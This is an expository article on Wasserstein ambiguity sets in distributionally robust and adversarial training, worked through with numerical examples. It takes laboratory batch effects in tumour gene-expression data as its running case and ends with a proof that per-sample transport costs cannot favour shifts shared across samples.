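# Wasserstein ambiguity sets in adversarial training, and the problem of shifts shared across samples

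## Background: training against a set of possible data distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation is a way of choosing a model, or making any other decision, when the exact probability distribution of the data is unknown. The modeller specifies a set of distributions that the data might follow, called the ambiguity set, and picks the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss over that set. In machine learning, the set usually contains the distributions close to that of the training data. A common measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The method overlaps with adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples that an optimiser has altered to raise the model's loss.

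The usual transport cost measures the movement of each sample separately, but many real changes in data affect a whole set of samples at once. When a laboratory changes its reagents, for example, all its later measurements shift in much the same way. The usual cost is no lower for such a shared shift than for unrelated movements of the same size, and researchers have proposed several ways to change that.

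### From average loss to worst-case loss

Suppose a training set has n samples, each with a feature vector x_i and a label y_i. A model with parameters θ incurs a loss ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i) on sample i, which is large when its prediction is bad. Empirical risk minimisation, the standard way to train, looks for the lowest average loss:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

Standard training minimises the expected loss under the empirical distribution P_n, which puts probability mass 1/n on each of the n training samples. This is sensible if the test samples come from the same source as the training samples. If they do not, a low average loss on the training samples is little guarantee of a low loss on the test samples.

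*Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017) gives an example with only two models to choose from. The training data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, but later data may reach 2. The first model has a loss of 1 everywhere. The second has zero loss on values below 1 and a very large loss α on values of 1 or more. Empirical risk minimisation always picks the second model, even though a slight upward drift in the data would make its average loss very large.

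Adversarial training replaces each sample by the worst point in its neighbourhood:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x_i + δ_i, y_i)

The vector δ_i is the displacement of sample i, and ε caps its length. The inner maximisation searches for the most harmful change while the model stays fixed. Researchers usually describe this search as the work of an adversary. The outer minimisation then adjusts the model, which makes the whole a minimax problem. In practice, an algorithm alternates between some gradient steps on the δ_i that raise the loss and a step on θ that lowers it. In *Group-Structured Adversarial Training*, Farnia, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) credit this worst-case reading to a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues, and point out that the adversary in it perturbs each sample independently.

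The distributional version gives the adversary a whole distribution Q to choose:

minimise over θ: max over Q in the ambiguity set of E_Q[ℓ(θ; X, Y)]

Everything then depends on which distributions the set contains.

### Measuring distance by transport

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, picture two distributions as two piles of sand. A coupling, or transport plan, is an instruction for reshaping one pile into the other: it states how much sand goes from each origin to each destination. Formally it is a joint distribution of an original point Z and a new point Z′, where Z on its own follows the first distribution P and Z′ on its own follows the second distribution Q. The ground cost c(z, z′) is the price of moving one unit of mass from z to z′. The Wasserstein distance comes from the cheapest plan:

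W_c(P, Q) = minimum over all couplings of P and Q of E[c(Z, Z′)]

A case with three points shows the calculation. Let P have mass 1/3 at each of the points 0, 1 and 3, and let Q have mass 1/3 at each of 1, 2 and 4. Three of the possible plans are these:

| Plan | Distances moved | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1, 1→2, 3→4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0→2, 1→1, 3→4 | 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 5/3 |
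| 0→4, 1→1, 3→2 | 4, 0, 1 | 5/3 | 17/3 |

Every plan has an average distance of at least 1, even if it splits the mass of a point between several destinations. This is because the mean of the points has to rise from 4/3 to 7/3, and the average distance travelled is never smaller than the change in the mean. The average squared distance is never smaller than the square of the average distance, so its minimum is also 1. The first two plans tie when the ground cost is plain distance, but the plan that shifts every point by one step is better under squared distance, which penalises long moves.

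The Wasserstein distance of order p uses the p-th power of distance as its ground cost and takes the p-th root of the minimum transport cost. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) omits the root, so a limit on W_c is a limit on the transport cost itself.

### The ambiguity set and its two forms

A Wasserstein ambiguity set is a ball around the training data. It contains every distribution Q with W_c(Q, P_n) ≤ ρ, where the radius ρ is the adversary's total budget. The alternative is to set no budget and charge the adversary a price λ, the penalty, for each unit of transport cost:

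minimise over θ: max over Q of { E_Q[ℓ(θ; X, Y)] − λ W_c(Q, P_n) }

A high penalty coefficient λ has the same kind of effect as a small radius, and a duality theorem makes the correspondence exact. The two forms still behave differently, as a numerical version of Lee and Raginsky's example shows. Suppose there are 20 samples, the largest at 0.9, with a loss α of 100 and distance as the ground cost. With a radius of 0.002, the adversary can move a mass of 0.02 from 0.9 to 1. This is less than half the mass of one sample, but it raises the fragile model's expected loss from 0 to 2, so the steady model, with its loss of 1, is now better. Under a penalty, the adversary moves every sample for which the gain of 100 exceeds λ times the distance to 1. At λ = 500 it moves every sample above 0.8, but at λ = 2,000 it moves none, and the fragile model's loss is again 0. A radius therefore fixes how much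 change the model must withstand, whereas under a penalty the amount of change depends on the model and the data. Sinha and colleagues, who write γ for λ, nevertheless chose the penalty because the problem with an arbitrary fixed radius is intractable for deep networks.

Ordinary adversarial training fits the same scheme. Its cap ε applies to each sample, so the relevant distance between distributions is the longest move in the plan, known as the ∞-Wasserstein distance. A cap on the average transport cost is looser, because the adversary can use the whole allowance on a few vulnerable samples and leave the rest alone.

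An older way to define the ball uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all points z of Q(z) log(Q(z)/P(z)). This is infinite whenever Q puts mass on a point where P has none, so a ball around the training data contains only reweightings of the training samples. The adversary can give a rare sample more weight but cannot add a new one. In the three-point case, the distribution on 1, 2 and 4 lies outside the ball for any finite radius, although each point has moved by only one step. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) contains a short proof that the adversary is still confined to the observed points when the radius limits a weighted sum of transport cost and Kullback–Leibler divergence, for any positive weight on the divergence.

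Swapping P and Q in the formula gives a divergence with the opposite fault. As Gao and Kleywegt explain in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), the adversary can then move some mass to any point, however extreme, and the amount depends only on the radius. A transport ball also allows new points, but the farther the adversary moves mass, the less it can move. The ball contains both continuous and discrete distributions, which *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) gives as one reason to prefer it. Allowing new points matters a great deal for data from a new laboratory, since hardly any new measurement will exactly match an old one.

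### Samples from several laboratories

Consider a classifier that assigns tumours to one of two types on the basis of gene expression, the activity levels of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. Four laboratories supply 100 training samples each, and a fifth laboratory will use the classifier. Each laboratory distorts its measurements in its own way. The simplest description of the distortion is a vector b_k, with one entry per gene, that laboratory k adds to every sample:

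x_i = s_i + b_k

Here s_i is the profile that a neutral measurement would give, and the distortion b_k is a batch effect. A batch, in the sense of *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, is a set of samples that share some aspect of their processing, such as the day, the instrument or the operator. A group is any set of samples that share a source of variation, such as the 100 samples from one laboratory. A minibatch, by contrast, is a random draw of training samples for one step of the training algorithm. A minibatch of 40 would hold about ten samples from each laboratory.

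Differences between laboratories can be larger than the biological differences under study. In *A real-world multi-center RNA-seq benchmarking study* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 45 laboratories sequenced the same 24 RNA samples, each using its own protocol and analysis. Some of the samples came from members of one family and differed only slightly. For these, the laboratories disagreed by more than the samples differed biologically, even when expression was reported relative to another sample. The correlation with reference values averaged 0.865 but ranged from 0.288 to 0.978. Part of that spread comes from noise and low-quality individual samples, so it does not measure batch effects alone. *Complementary structure of statistical significance and predictive relevance*, a study of tissue classification in cattle, shows batch effects more clearly. The main axes of variation in its data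 separated samples by source dataset rather than by tissue.

Biologists have many algorithms for removing batch effects before training, but Hui, Kong and Goh (2024) explain in *Thinking points for effective batch correction on biomedical data* that, however clean the training data, each new set of test data given to the finished classifier has its own batch effect. The common vector b_k is also only a first approximation. Hui, Kong and Goh warn that the additive formula is just one possibility. A batch effect can stretch measurements as well as shift them, and it can affect some genes but not others. *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect* adds that samples within a single collection can also differ for technical reasons, so the average difference between two collections probably understates the effect.

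The approximation does say exactly what kind of displacement to expect. To turn the training data into what the fifth laboratory would have measured, one has to move each sample from laboratory k by δ_i = b_5 − b_k. There are 400 samples but only four different displacements, one per group. If a correction algorithm has already brought the four training laboratories to a common baseline, a single displacement remains for all 400. That is a universal perturbation: one vector δ, applied identically to every sample. The term comes from work on image classifiers, where an adversary looks for one pattern that does the most harm when added to every picture:

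max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(θ; x_i + δ, y_i)

The only difference from the inner maximisation of ordinary adversarial training is that δ has lost its index i.

### From portfolios to neural networks

Kuhn and colleagues trace distributionally robust optimisation to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. For decades, most ambiguity sets were like Scarf's, containing all distributions with given moments. Very different distributions can share moments, so these sets include implausible cases that ample data would rule out. Balls around the observed data avoid this because reducing the radius leaves fewer distributions in the set. Pflug and Wozabal were the first to study a ball defined by a transport cost, in a 2007 paper on choosing investment portfolios.

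In *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) applied the transport ball to logistic regression. Their ground cost is ‖x − x′‖ + κ|y − y′|/2 with labels of +1 and −1, so flipping a label adds κ. They proved that the minimax problem is equivalent to a convex program, which ordinary solvers can handle for most common norms. When κ is infinite, labels cannot change, and the problem reduces to the already widely used method of logistic regression with a penalty on the size of the weights. The strength of the penalty equals the radius of the ball.

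The 2015 paper used the ball to make up for a shortage of data. It assumes that training and test samples come from the same distribution, and the radius its guarantee requires falls to zero as the number of samples grows. The laboratory case is different, because a thousand more samples from the first four laboratories would bring the data no closer to the fifth. In 2017, Lee and Raginsky addressed this kind of problem by putting the ball around the true distribution behind the training data, to cover drift between training and use. They studied a model that minimises the worst-case loss on a finite sample, and proved bounds on how well it does on the worst distribution in that ball. In the same year, Sinha and colleagues applied the approach to deep networks, with a procedure that took five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

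All of this work computes the transport cost separately for each sample. Farnia and colleagues observed in 2021 that, with an ordinary transport cost, the adversary still generates its perturbations independently across samples, and the cost cannot capture structure that the samples share. They had in mind batch effects and differences between cell types that alter the same few genes in every sample. They did not prove the observation.

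Suppose that one gene reads 4.5 in tumours of type A and 5.5 in tumours of type B, and that the classifier separates them with a threshold of 5. If the fifth laboratory adds 0.8 to every reading, type A samples rise to 5.3 and are misclassified, while type B samples are still classified correctly. An adversary who can move each sample by 0.8 in either direction can make every prediction wrong by raising type A to 5.3 and lowering type B to 4.7. Each sample moves as far as before, but no laboratory with an additive batch effect produces such data, because the effect adds the same amount to every reading whatever the tumour type. Since the shift expected at test time is common to a whole group, what should the training procedure let the adversary do?

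## Setting up and solving the problem with a per-sample cost

The usual approach lets the adversary move each sample freely and assigns a separate cost to each move. Training this way requires a ground cost, a method for finding the worst case, and a radius or penalty to limit the movement. These choices interact because the worst case is easy to find under some costs and penalties and practically impossible under others.

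### The ground cost

Most work on neural networks uses the squared Euclidean distance between feature vectors and puts an infinite price on changing a label:

c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖² if y′ = y, and ∞ if not

Every distribution in the ball then has the same proportion of each label as the training data. In the tumour example, the adversary can distort the expression profile of a type A sample, but it cannot relabel the sample as type B or make type A more common. Sinha and colleagues point out that the same method can protect features. If changing any pixel outside a small region has infinite cost, the adversary can alter only that region. A biologist who knew that a new reagent affects only certain genes could hold the others fixed.

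Squared distance combines displacements in different features, so their units matter. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to keep a pole upright on a moving cart when the pole's mass and length are uncertain. They divided each displacement by the width of that quantity's range, because otherwise the choice of units would affect how much a change in mass counts relative to a change in length. For gene expression, one could divide each gene's displacement by its typical variation between laboratories. A shift of a given size would then add less to the squared distance in genes that laboratories measure less consistently.

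### From one distribution to n separate searches

The adversary's problem looks hopeless at first, because it is a search over all probability distributions. A short argument reduces it to one search per sample. Hold the model fixed, write ℓ(z) for its loss at the point z = (x, y), and start with the penalty form:

max over Q of { E_Q[ℓ(Z′)] − λ W_c(Q, P_n) }

The transport cost W_c is a minimum over couplings, and the minus sign turns it into a maximum. The adversary can therefore choose the coupling directly, and Q is simply the distribution of the destinations. The problem becomes

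max over couplings that start from P_n of E[ℓ(Z′) − λ c(Z, Z′)]

Since P_n has mass 1/n at each training sample, such a coupling consists of n distributions, one for each sample, which state where that sample's mass goes. No constraint ties them together, because Q is free to be whatever results. For sample i, the adversary wants the highest possible average of ℓ(z) − λ c(z_i, z). An average never exceeds the largest value in it, so the adversary can do no better than to send all the mass of sample i to the best single point. The worst case is

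(1/n) Σ_i φ_λ(z_i), where φ_λ(z_i) = max over z of { ℓ(z) − λ c(z_i, z) }

With a radius, there is one more step. Take any Q in the ball and any λ ≥ 0. Since W_c(Q, P_n) is at most ρ, adding λ(ρ − W_c(Q, P_n)) to the expected loss cannot lower it:

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ λρ + E_Q[ℓ] − λ W_c(Q, P_n) ≤ λρ + (1/n) Σ_i φ_λ(z_i)

Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case, and the duality theorem states that the lowest of these bounds is exact:

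max over Q with W_c(Q, P_n) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + (1/n) Σ_i φ_λ(z_i) }

The bound is exact because the worst-case loss is a concave function of the radius ρ. It is concave because an equal mixture of a distribution at cost ρ₁ and another at cost ρ₂ has a cost of at most (ρ₁ + ρ₂)/2, and its expected loss is the average of theirs. At each positive radius, some straight line therefore touches the function's graph and lies nowhere below it. The slope of that line is the minimising λ, which is the extra loss the adversary gains per unit of extra radius. Sinha and colleagues state the theorem for continuous losses and costs. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, give a version for any measurable loss that is bounded below. Their version allows infinite costs, so it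 covers frozen labels.

We can check this on Lee and Raginsky's fragile model, with the same 20 samples, loss of 100 and radius of 0.002 as before. When λ is near 1,000, only the sample at 0.9 matters, and the bound is 0.002λ + max(0, 100 − 0.1λ)/20. The bound falls until λ reaches 1,000 and then rises, so its minimum is 2, which matches the earlier result.

At λ = 1,000, the penalty for moving this sample equals the gain in loss. With a radius of 0.002, the adversary moves two fifths of the sample's mass, the most the radius allows. Every radius up to 0.005 corresponds to this same λ. As λ is lowered gradually, nothing moves until it falls just below 1,000, where the transport cost jumps to 0.005. With a discontinuous loss like this one, no choice of λ makes the separate searches return the distribution for a radius of 0.002.

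### Ordinary adversarial training as a special case

Suppose that moving a sample costs nothing up to a distance ε and is infinitely expensive beyond it, with labels frozen as before. Multiplying zero or infinity by a positive λ changes nothing, so φ_λ(z_i) is the highest loss within distance ε of the sample, whatever the price. Only the term λρ still depends on λ, and it shrinks to nothing as λ approaches zero. The worst case is then

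(1/n) Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x_i + δ_i, y_i)

This is the objective of ordinary adversarial training. The radius ρ has dropped out, and ε alone limits the adversary.

Birrell and Shen also study costs with a softer edge, which are zero up to ε and then rise with the excess distance. Suppose the cost beyond ε is at least s per unit of excess distance, and the loss never changes by more than K per unit of distance. If λ is at least K/s, the adversary gains nothing by moving a sample farther than ε, and the result is again ordinary adversarial training. If λ is smaller, the adversary moves a sample beyond ε only to reach an especially damaging point nearby. They cite earlier experiments in which soft edges produced more robust models than hard ones.

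A hard edge also has a statistical drawback, which Kim and Kwon (2026) demonstrate with a three-point example in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*. Three classes each have a third of the total mass, concentrated at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) respectively. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the two coordinates, and ε is 1. The adversary can move all three classes to the origin, where no classifier can tell them apart, so the best achievable error rate is 2/3. If the third point is shifted left by any amount, however small, the adversary can no longer move it anywhere that it can move either of the other two. A classifier can then always identify the third class and has to guess only between the others, so the best achievable error rate drops to 1/3.

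An arbitrarily small error in the data can thus halve the estimated risk. Kim and Kwon prove that this cannot happen with costs such as (distance/ε)^p for p > 1. As the training distribution approaches the true one, any limit of the best classifiers and attacks is optimal for the true distribution. Their theory allows every possible classifier rather than a particular kind of network. When p is large, the cost is close to a hard cutoff at distance ε, so it can approximate ordinary adversarial training without losing this stability.

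### A loss with an exact solution

When the loss is linear, ℓ(z) = a·z, and the cost is squared distance, each sample's search has a closed-form solution. Moving sample i by δ changes the objective by a·δ − λ‖δ‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = a/(2λ), so every sample moves by the same vector, and each move raises the objective by ‖a‖²/(4λ).

With a radius, the worst case is the mean loss plus the smallest value of λρ + ‖a‖²/(4λ). The minimum is at λ = ‖a‖/(2√ρ), which gives

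worst-case loss = mean loss + ‖a‖√ρ

For a = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.04, the Lagrange multiplier is 12.5. Every sample moves by (0.12, 0.16), a distance of 0.2, and the expected loss rises by exactly 1. Robust training with this loss amounts to penalizing the norm of a, much as it does in logistic regression with fixed labels.

The samples move together here only because the loss has the same slope everywhere. If the slope depends on the label, as in ℓ = −y(w·x) with labels of +1 and −1, the two classes move in opposite directions.

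### Gradient ascent from each sample

A neural network has no such formula, so Sinha and colleagues search numerically. At each training step, their algorithm draws some samples and, starting from each x_i, runs gradient ascent over x on ℓ(θ; x, y_i) − λ‖x − x_i‖² (15 steps in their experiments). It then updates θ with the gradient of the loss at the new points, treating those points as fixed. This is valid at a maximum because, although the best point shifts as θ changes, a small shift there has no first-order effect on the objective.

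The ascent reliably finds the maximum if the penalty is strong enough. Let L be the smoothness constant of the loss in its input, meaning that the gradients at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points. The loss can then curve upwards by at most L, while the penalty term curves downwards by 2λ. If

λ > L/2

the downward curvature wins everywhere. The function is strongly concave, with a single peak, and each ascent step with a suitable step size cuts the remaining distance to it by at least a fixed proportion. (Sinha and colleagues write the threshold as L because they scale the cost differently.) They prove that training then converges towards a stationary point at the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent. Stopping each ascent a little early adds only a fixed error.

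They also obtain a certificate of robustness from the same calculation. Let ρ̂ be the average cost of the adversary's moves at penalty λ. The average of φ_λ is then the average loss at the new points minus λρ̂. The dual formula for a ball of radius ρ̂ adds λρ̂ back, which leaves the average loss at the new points. That average is therefore the exact worst-case loss over the ball of radius ρ̂ around the training data, and the same calculation works for a test set. A guarantee for the true distribution needs an additional error term, which Sinha and colleagues concede may be too large for security-critical use. The certificate also depends on finding the highest peak for every sample. If some searches end on lower peaks, the calculated loss is too low and the model looks more robust than it is.

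This is a serious problem for networks, because a penalty above L/2 usually means that the adversary can barely move the samples. At the maximum, the gradients of the loss and the penalty have equal norms, so the length of the displacement is the norm of the loss gradient there divided by 2λ. Suppose that the gradient norm is 10 and L is 10,000. Then λ must exceed 5,000, and every sample moves less than 0.001. The standard attack on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, moves each image by up to 0.5. Displacements of that size require a λ of about 10, which is 500 times smaller than the guarantee requires.

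These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can calculate L exactly for a large network. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite upper bounds of around one million for a simpler constant, which limits how fast the output of AlexNet, an early image classifier, can change. They expect L to be at least as hard to bound. Networks with ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero, generally have no finite L, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations.

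Sinha and colleagues trained a smooth network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found that the function the adversary maximizes was strongly concave for 98% of the training images at the penalty λ they used. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they write that every reasonable λ makes the search nonconcave. But the adversary in the MNIST experiment was mild. Sinha and colleagues describe their method as a heuristic against strong adversaries, and it did worse than its competitors there.

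### A property of the best moves

Below the threshold, the ascent from a sample may stop on a minor peak although a much better one exists elsewhere. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues derived a test that can expose such failures. Let z_i* be the best destination for sample i under squared distance. It must be at least as good for sample i as the destination of any other sample j:

ℓ(z_i*) − λ‖z_i* − z_i‖² ≥ ℓ(z_j*) − λ‖z_j* − z_i‖²

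Now exchange the destinations among the samples in any way, so that sample i receives the destination of sample σ(i), and add up the inequalities. The same losses appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

Σ_i ‖z_i* − z_i‖² ≤ Σ_i ‖z_σ(i)* − z_i‖²

No exchange of destinations can reduce the total squared distance. Mathematicians call a map with this property cyclically monotone.

The Monge gap of a set of moves is the average squared distance that the samples travel minus the lowest average that would produce the same set of destinations. If the gap is positive, the adversary could redistribute the same destinations among the samples, which would reduce the transport penalty and leave the expected loss unchanged. Its result therefore falls short of the true worst case by at least λ times the gap. If the loss is convex in θ, the trained model's excess worst-case loss is at most the usual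 optimisation error plus the adversary's average shortfall during training.

With one-dimensional data and small enough steps, separate ascent never wastes transport in this way. For two samples to change order they would first have to meet, and at the meeting point the loss pulls both equally while the penalty pulls each back towards its own side. In two dimensions they can go around each other. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give an example with a loss that has two peaks, one of height 200 at (6, 2) and one of height 500 at (−6, −2). Both peaks are long in the horizontal direction and narrow in the vertical. The samples start at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and λ is 3. The upper sample climbs the nearby low peak on the right and the lower sample climbs the high peak on the left, so their paths cross. From the loss function and the end points in the paper one can work out what the adversary gives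 up:

| Assignment | Destination of (−1, 1) | Destination of (1, −1) | Average loss minus transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ascent | (2.17, 1.98) | (−3.96, −2.00) | 259 |
| Destinations exchanged | (−3.96, −2.00) | (2.17, 1.98) | 272 |
| Both on the high peak | (−3.96, −2.00) | (−3.96, −2.00) | 403 |

The Monge gap is about 4.3, and the exchange recovers three times that amount. Sending both samples to the high peak gains ten times as much as the exchange. The greater failure is that the upper sample never reached the high peak, and the wasted transport is a symptom of this. This failure can also stop training. In the paper's training problem, which uses the same two samples and a single model parameter, the gradient at the badly chosen points is exactly zero, so separate ascent never changes the parameter, whereas better destinations do.

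For classifiers with frozen labels, the losses in the proof cancel only between samples of the same class, because a destination must produce the same loss for whichever sample is moved there. In the single-gene example, the adversary moved a type A sample and a type B sample past each other so that the classifier got both wrong. Exchanging their destinations would eliminate most of the movement, but the classifier would then get both right. Cyclical monotonicity is therefore required within each class but not across classes.

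### Two ways to enforce the property

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues turn the test into two training methods. One of them, multi-start particle ascent, pools the perturbed points of a minibatch and assigns each sample the best point in the pool, weighing the loss there against the cost of moving there from the sample's own starting position. Several samples may be assigned the same point. Gradient ascent then continues from the new positions, and the two steps alternate for a few rounds, ending with a reassignment. In the two-peak example, the upper sample moves to the lower one's position before any ascent, and both then climb the high peak.

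After the final reassignment, no sample would have a better objective value at another's destination, so by the argument above, the moves are cyclically monotone within the minibatch. The paper also proves that the method comes as close as desired to the true worst case if the minibatch is large enough. But the required size grows exponentially with the number of features, so the theorem offers no practical assurance for images with 3,072 pixel values. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the minibatch size. Reassignment can make the result worse for an individual sample if it replaces a starting point that leads to a high peak with one that has a better value at first but leads to a lower peak.

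The other method replaces the separate searches with a single map from original to perturbed points. A classical theorem states that a map is cyclically monotone exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function, called a convex potential, or a subgradient where the function has kinks. For example, the shift z + b is the gradient of ‖z‖²/2 + b·z. The paper represents the potential by an input-convex neural network. The network's output is convex in its input because the weights between its hidden layers are positive and its activations are convex and increasing. Training alternates between gradient steps that strengthen the map and a step that improves the classifier. Unlike the reassigned points, the map is defined for samples outside the minibatch.

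Neither method changes the cost, which is still a sum of per-sample terms. The connections between samples arise because the optimal moves must together be cyclically monotone. If every separate search found its global maximum, the moves would have this property automatically and reassignment could not improve them. Removing one sample would not change the best destination of any other. Cyclical monotonicity also does not make displacements similar. For example, a map that doubles every coordinate is cyclically monotone, but it moves samples on opposite sides of the origin in opposite directions. The shift z + b is cyclically monotone too, but its cost is not reduced for being shared across samples.

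### Results on CIFAR-10

To compare the methods, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained an image classifier normally for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, then trained a copy of it against each adversary for another 50. All the penalised methods used λ = 30. The test attack, AutoAttack, could move each image by up to 0.5. It combines several attacks, one of which does not use gradients, so a network cannot pass merely because its gradients are uninformative. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "new photographs" are CIFAR-10.1, a later set of images from the same ten classes, and the corrupted images have noise, blur or weather effects.

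| Training method | Original test images | AutoAttack | New photographs | Corrupted images | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.12 | 0.20 | 87.12 | 81.92 | – |
| Adversarial training, cap of 0.5 | 90.05 | 50.26 | 80.28 | 79.89 | 659 |
| Separate ascent | 90.08 | 48.86 | 80.27 | 79.20 | 1,320 |
| Unrestricted map | 89.46 | 44.27 | 80.01 | 77.26 | 11,051 |
| Ascent with reassignment | 91.39 | 54.47 | 82.23 | 83.23 | 3,612 |
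| Convex-potential map | 91.41 | 57.71 | 82.56 | 82.77 | 4,037 |

Reassignment raises AutoAttack accuracy by 5.6 points over separate ascent, and the convex potential raises it by 8.9. Both also lose less accuracy on the original images, but they take roughly three times the computation. According to the main text of the paper, the convex-potential method is faster than every other distributionally robust baseline, but separate ascent took a third of the time. These times are for one pass through the data on four graphics processors, according to the appendix.

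The gains are large, but the evidence that they come from cyclical monotonicity is weaker. Separate ascent had a measured Monge gap of 0.0008, which at λ = 30 implies a shortfall of only 0.024 in the loss. A sampling-based method in the same comparison had a gap seven times as large and still did slightly better under AutoAttack, at 50.37%. Reassignment also helped in a regression experiment with one-dimensional uncertainty, even though separate ascent is already cyclically monotone there. As in the two-peak example, the benefit seems to come largely from giving each search more places to start.

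The convex-potential results support the same conclusion. The unrestricted map, a network of the same depth and width without the convexity constraint, was the weakest robust method in the table, so the constraint appears to matter. But the potential also contains a quadratic term, whose rank limits how many directions that term can use to move an image. Accuracy under a standard gradient attack was 47.56% with a rank of 16 and 58.11% with a rank of 512, compared with 52.41% for separate ascent. Both versions are cyclically monotone by construction, so this property does not make up for an adversary having too little freedom to find harmful moves.

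With the same λ, a better search may move the images farther and so train the classifier against larger changes. To account for this in their experiments, Sinha and colleagues measured the average transport cost of their adversary and gave the competing methods a matching cap.

The table's results are disappointing for shifts that nobody designed as attacks. On the new photographs, ordinary training beat every robust method, and it beat the convex potential by 4.6 points. On corrupted images, reassignment was 6 points better than ordinary training at the highest of five severity levels but 2 points worse at the lowest. The clearest success outside adversarial attacks was the cart and pole, where the uncertainty has only two dimensions. The controller kept the pole up for an average of 829 steps out of 1,000 with a convex potential, 342 with separate ascent and 186 with ordinary training.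 Under stronger gravity, which was absent from training, the averages fell to 473, 238 and 158.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues lowered the penalty λ from 60 to 30 in five stages, keeping the map and the classifier from one stage to the next. This gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 58.92%, compared with 57.71% for training at a fixed λ of 30 with the same number of ascent steps. Training at a fixed λ of 30 with two and a half times as many steps gave 58.81%.

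### Choosing the radius or the penalty

If the radius only compensates for limited data, it can shrink as the sample grows, and Kuhn and colleagues note that the problem then eventually reduces to minimising the expected loss under the true distribution. The radius has to stay fixed if it covers a change of laboratory.

For the fixed case, Birrell and Shen compare the lowest worst-case loss that any model in the class can achieve on the n training samples with the lowest achievable on the true distribution. If the loss lies between 0 and β, the probability that one exceeds the other by 2D_n + t or more is at most exp(−2nt²/β²). Here D_n measures the complexity of the models and the cost, and it shrinks as n grows under suitable assumptions. With β = 1, n = 400 and t = 0.1, the probability is at most about 0.0003. An earlier result for the same setting gets weaker as the radius shrinks, but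 this bound does not depend on the radius. Statistical error is therefore no reason to prefer one radius to another, and the modeller can choose the radius according to the expected shift.

Kim and Kwon's bound is much less favourable. For costs such as (distance/ε)^p, the expected excess risk of the trained classifier falls at a rate of n^(−1/d) with d ≥ 3 features. With ten features, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as much data, and with thousands of genes the bound is useless. The bounds differ largely because Kim and Kwon allow any classifier, while Birrell and Shen restrict the class of models and account for its complexity through D_n.

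Both results assume that the training samples are independent draws from one distribution. The 400 tumour samples do not meet this assumption if the aim is to learn how laboratories differ, because they contain only four batch effects. Even if the worst-case loss around these four laboratories is estimated with little statistical error, the fifth may lie outside the ball.

Kim and Kwon's cost suggests a simple way to set the penalty λ. Their loss is at most 1, so the adversary cannot gain more than 1 by moving a sample and has no reason to move it farther than ε. By the same reasoning, setting λ = β/ε² keeps every displacement within ε when the cost is squared distance and the loss lies between 0 and β. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no upper limit, so one can instead train at a trial value of λ, measure the average transport cost ρ̂, and adjust λ until ρ̂ is close to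 the intended radius.

The size of a batch effect determines the intended radius. If the new laboratory adds the same vector b to every sample, the squared-distance transport cost between the old data and the new is exactly ‖b‖². A shift of 0.8 in one gene requires a radius of 0.64, and a shift of 0.8 in each of 1,000 genes requires 640. The ball also contains every other distribution the adversary can reach by moving samples an average squared distance of at most 640, whether or not the samples shift together.

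## Why a per-sample cost cannot favour shifts shared across samples

At every radius, a ball that contains a shared shift also contains the result of any unrelated movements of the same size. The proof is short, but it has to allow for an optimal transport plan that may differ from the movements that produced the new data.

### The claim and its proof

Let the ground cost be squared distance with fixed labels, and suppose that the adversary moves each sample i by δ_i. This plan costs

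(1/n) Σ_i ‖δ_i‖²

Replacing each δ_i by R_i δ_i, where R_i is a rotation or reflection that may differ from sample to sample, does not change the length of any displacement, so the cost stays the same. If every sample originally moved by the same vector b, the new displacements may share only their length, but both plans cost ‖b‖². With a single gene, R_i can only keep or reverse the sign of δ_i, so the 400 tumour samples have 2^400 patterns of movement with equal cost. Only two of these patterns move all the samples in the same direction, and only 16 move all the samples within each laboratory in the same direction.

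Whether a distribution lies in the ball depends on the cheapest plan, so the argument needs another step. Write Q_b for the training data after a shared shift b, and Q for the training data after any displacements no longer than b. Then

W_c(Q, P_n) ≤ ‖b‖² = W_c(Q_b, P_n)

The inequality holds because moving each sample by its displacement is a plan that costs at most ‖b‖². The equality holds because every plan that turns P_n into Q_b has mean displacement b and so, as in the three-point case, costs at least ‖b‖². Every ball around P_n that contains Q_b therefore also contains Q, so no choice of radius includes the shared shift but excludes opposed shifts of the same size.

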